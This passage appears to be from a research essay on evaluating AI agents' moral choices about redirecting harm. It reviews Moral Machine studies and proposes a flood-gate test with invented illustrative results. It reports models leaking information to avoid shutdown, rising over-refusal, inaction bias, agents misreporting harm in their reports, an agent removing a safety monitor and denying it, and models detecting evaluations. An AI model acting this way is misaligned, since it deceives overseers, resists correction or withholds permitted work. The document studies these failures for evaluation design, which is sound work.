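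In the 2025 version of the Spec, a user and an agent agree on a "scope of autonomy" that includes acceptable side effects and how to trade them off. The district could use this scope to set an exact rule that the agent must never send water across the district's boundary. Without such an instruction, the choice depends on the model's judgement, which has to be tested to be known.

### The Moral Machine and its descendants

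Most tests of how language models handle such choices are based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Awad and colleagues reported in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Visitors saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it would kill. The experiment collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. It varied nine factors, including the victims' age, their number, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to stay on course or swerve to spare them. The factors varied independently, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each. On average, people slightly preferred the car to stay on course, but this was the weakest of the nine preferences.

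The stay-or-swerve factor measures reluctance to redirect harm and reluctance to intervene together. Staying on course is always both the option in which the car does nothing new and the option that leaves the danger where it was already heading, so someone who dislikes intervening and someone who objects to endangering safe people will give the same answers. The number of victims is easier to separate because it varies independently of the car's direction. Because the brakes have failed, no option reduces the harm without moving it, so the experiment cannot show whether anybody would choose a smaller reduction to avoid moving the danger.

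Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on these scenarios. The models' answers broadly matched human preferences, such as saving humans over pets and more people over fewer, but the preferences were often stronger. In a follow-up, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models. Proprietary models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters gave answers fairly close to human ones, though newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones. We can learn little about redirection from how close a model's answers are to the human average, because the human answers have the same ambiguity.

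Wording is another possible explanation for a model's answers. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on dilemmas translated into more than 100 languages. The models' agreement with human preferences varied considerably between languages. The researchers also checked whether paraphrasing a question changed the answer. Their study covers species, gender, fitness, status, age and number of lives but omits the stay-or-swerve factor, so it measures how unstable such answers are, not whether models distinguish moving a danger from leaving it alone.

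### Models that prefer to do nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested inaction more directly in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 22 dilemmas to several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and to 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, and endorsed inaction more often in dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules.

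A second study, with 474 participants, repeated this result and found that most of the models also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to do something and when asked whether to refrain from doing it. A researcher who asks only whether a car should swerve would then record this bias as an objection to swerving. Asking the question both ways cancels most of this effect. The same biases appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

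The researchers also compared models with and without the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that this training probably causes both biases. The models date from 2024, so the biases may be larger or smaller in newer ones. Still, the finding makes it hard to interpret any test in which the harmless choice is also to do nothing. The dilemmas also do not compare stopping a threat with redirecting it, so a model's preference for inaction could be entirely separate from its attitude to redirection.

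OpenAI's 2025 rules suggest another reason a model may appear cautious. Under these rules, a model should not change how it interprets higher-level rules because a message claims that thousands of people will die unless it acts. This is a sensible protection against manipulation, but a trolley problem typed into a chat window looks much like such a message, so a model that refuses to pull the switch may only be treating the scenario as false.

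### Agents with tools

A model that gives good answers may still act differently when it has tools and a job to finish. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan et al., 2023) describes the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which scores agents as they play 134 text-based adventure games. Labels on the scenes record whether the player's character deceives, steals or injures, along with the rewards for success. Agents can earn points by harming people, which makes the test closer to real work than a questionnaire is. But a count of injuries does not show whether the victims were already in danger.

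More recently, in *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) generated about 18,000 documents illustrating the principles in Claude's constitution and used them to train small add-ons for open models of up to 8 billion parameters. One of their tests, devised by Lynch and colleagues in 2025, gives a model simulated access to tools such as email and an opportunity to leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. With the add-ons, the models almost never leaked the information.

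Including a summary of the constitution in the model's instructions also helped in the email test, but it had no significant effect in another set of misalignment tests. The same written values can change behaviour in one situation and not another, which is a good reason to test the model's conduct instead of relying on its developer's document.

The leak is new harm, since the embarrassing information threatened nobody until the model used it. The grader marks each run only as misaligned or not, so an agent that never uses its tools gets a perfect score. According to Lowet and Kurzeja, some versions of the add-ons also raised refusals of innocuous requests by 10 to 18 percentage points, so some of the improvement might come from a general reluctance to act. Testing that would require a matching scenario in which using email prevents harm without harming anyone.

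### A proposed test with matched floods

A test based on the flood gates can provide such a comparison. The design is a proposal, and its results are invented to show how to interpret them. The agent gets a river gauge, a map, a weather forecast and one gate. If it does nothing, 100 homes flood, each with the same number of people. If it opens the gate, 20 homes flood. The test has three versions, which differ only in whose homes those 20 are.

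| Homes that flood if the gate opens | Agent A opens the gate | Agent B opens the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of the original 100 | 90% | 60% |
| 20 safe homes in the same district | 60% | 60% |
| 20 safe homes in the next district | 85% | 60% |

In the first version the water goes into a basin, so opening the gate is mitigation, and refusing to open it cannot reflect an objection to redirection. Agent B refuses equally often in every version, so its reluctance to act does not depend on who would be harmed. Agent A opens the gate 30 percentage points less often when the water would flood safe homes in its own district. Both agents score 60% in the second version, so a test using only that version would rate them as equally cautious.

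Agent A's result in the third version is more worrying. The agent sends water to the neighbours almost as often as into an empty basin, which suggests that it protects only the people in its assignment. With 200 runs of each version, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 10 points, so it could explain the gap between 90% and 85% but is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap.

Each version should also describe the flooded homes in the same terms. The agent should have to issue a command for either choice, "open" or "keep closed", and the order of the two should vary. In half of the runs, the gate should be set to open automatically unless the agent cancels it. An agent that merely avoids acting will then let the gate open, however often it kept it shut in the other runs. This reversal also changes the baseline, because the people flooded by the open gate are now the ones who would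 lose their homes if nobody intervened, so it is better as a check for inaction than as another measure of redirection.

#### Finding the switching point

Real responders often have a third option that prevents less harm but doesn't shift any onto others. Here the agent can send crews with sandbags, which leaves 40 of the 100 homes flooded but harms nobody else. Diverting the water would save all 100 but flood some homes in the next district. The tester varies how many homes the diversion would flood and records how often the agent chooses it.

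| Homes newly flooded | Homes spared per home newly flooded | Runs in which the agent diverts |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 40 | 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 2 | 15% |
| 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 8 | 70% |
| 2 | 20 | 90% |

Because the comparison is with sandbags, only the last 40 homes count as spared. The agent diverts 50% of the time when it can spare between four and eight homes for each one it newly floods, or about five if the rate rises evenly each time this ratio doubles. An agent that only minimised the total number of flooded homes would divert as soon as the ratio exceeded one, and an agent under an absolute ban on diverting would never do so. An agent that often diverted at a ratio of 0.5 would be flooding two outside homes to save each of its own.

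This result also gives a value for the harm aversion λ in the formula from Richens and colleagues, under which an action is worthwhile when its benefit exceeds its harm multiplied by 1 + λ. A switching point of five therefore means that λ is four. The tester should repeat the series with ten times as many homes. If the switching point changes a lot, the agent is responding to the size of the disaster as well as to the ratio, and a single value of λ would not describe its behavior accurately.

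#### What to record

The simulator has to calculate losses for everyone the water could reach, including people outside the agent's district. The agent's score can be limited to its own district, as a real operator might choose, but the testers need the full record. CAGE Challenge 4 could not produce such a record because it includes no outside company for an attacker to turn to. Testers could also give the neighbouring district its own agent and gate, to see whether two automated defences send the same water back and forth.

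The instructions should mention the homes beyond the gate in half of the runs, and only the map should show them in the other half. If the agent diverts without opening the map in the map-only runs, it has failed to check for homes rather than decided that the transfer is acceptable, and better instructions might fix that.

Afterwards, the agent writes a short report to the district's manager. If the water went into the basin, a sentence such as "opening the gate cut the number of flooded homes from 100 to 20" is a complete account. If the water went next door, the numbers are still correct, but the sentence omits that the 20 homes belong to different people. Reviewers who do not know which version the agent faced can note whether each report mentions anyone newly flooded, and the testers can then compare these notes with the simulator's record. Suppose Agent A opened the gate in 170 of its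 200 runs in the third version, and 51 of those 170 reports mentioned the neighbours. In the other 119, or 70%, it would have presented a transfer of harm as a plain reduction.

This check is necessary because an agent's account of its work may be unreliable. In the network simulation described earlier, a model repeatedly wrote that it was still setting up a decoy while ordering something else. In a more serious case that Constantin mentions, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

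### Whether the results would mean anything

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Lowet and Kurzeja raise this worry about their own results, citing Needham and colleagues' *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). In that study, the best model scored 0.83 at distinguishing tests from real use and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Newer models may well do better.

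Under the October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task "shows signs of being" a simulation or evaluation. He wonders why the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects ought to count too. If models obeyed the rule fully, recognising a test would make no difference to how they act, but OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

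Using matched versions partly protects the results from an agent's suspicion that it is being tested. If the agent suspects a test in all three versions, its suspicion should affect its behavior similarly in each and leave the differences between them mostly intact. This doesn't hold if only the diversion version reminds the agent of a trolley problem. Testers can make that less likely by avoiding the usual trolley-problem vocabulary and placing the flood among weeks of routine gate adjustments. They can also search the agent's written reasoning for signs of suspicion and compare those runs with the rest, though an agent may be suspicious without writing it down.

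An agent's stated choices may also differ from its actual ones. For example, it may say it would never flood a neighbouring district, then do so after an hour of trying to keep its own dry. The best response is to measure both, by describing the scenario to one copy of the model and giving another copy control of a simulated gate. If the first says it would divert the water in 10% of runs and the second diverts it in 50%, the 40-point gap would be a reason for the district not to rely on interviews. Records from deployed systems would be stronger evidence than a simulation, provided that they include people outside the operator's area.

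A test can describe where an agent switches without grading it. The hardest objection to testing is that nobody agrees on the right answer, and this is a good reason not to score the switching point. Thomson, Kamm and Norcross would give different verdicts on the same diversion, and OpenAI writes that models often face questions with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". A description is still useful: a river authority that knows one agent switches at two and another at 20 can choose between them, and residents downstream can object to the choice.

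Testers can grade some of the behaviour without settling the argument. At a ratio of one, sandbags and diversion leave the same number of homes flooded. Kamm thinks redirection is wrong when it brings no gain, and someone who counts only totals has no reason to prefer it, so choosing the sandbags should satisfy both. A misleading report is also a fault under either view. Flooding more homes than the agent saves is even harder to defend, but the common enemy rule has sometimes let English landowners do much the same. A tester should therefore state which standard the grade applies.

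The remaining cases can be graded only against a rule that somebody has adopted. OpenAI's Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios released in March 2026, check whether models behave as the Spec intends. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the examples added to the Spec in October, several considerations already settle the answer, so the examples give little guidance in difficult cases. A pair of flood scenarios with equal totals would be a better example, but OpenAI would first have to decide what it wants the model to do. The operator could decide instead. If the river authority writes into the agent's scope that it may divert water only when doing so spares at least ten households for each one newly flooded, an agent that diverts water at a ratio of five to one has broken the rule.
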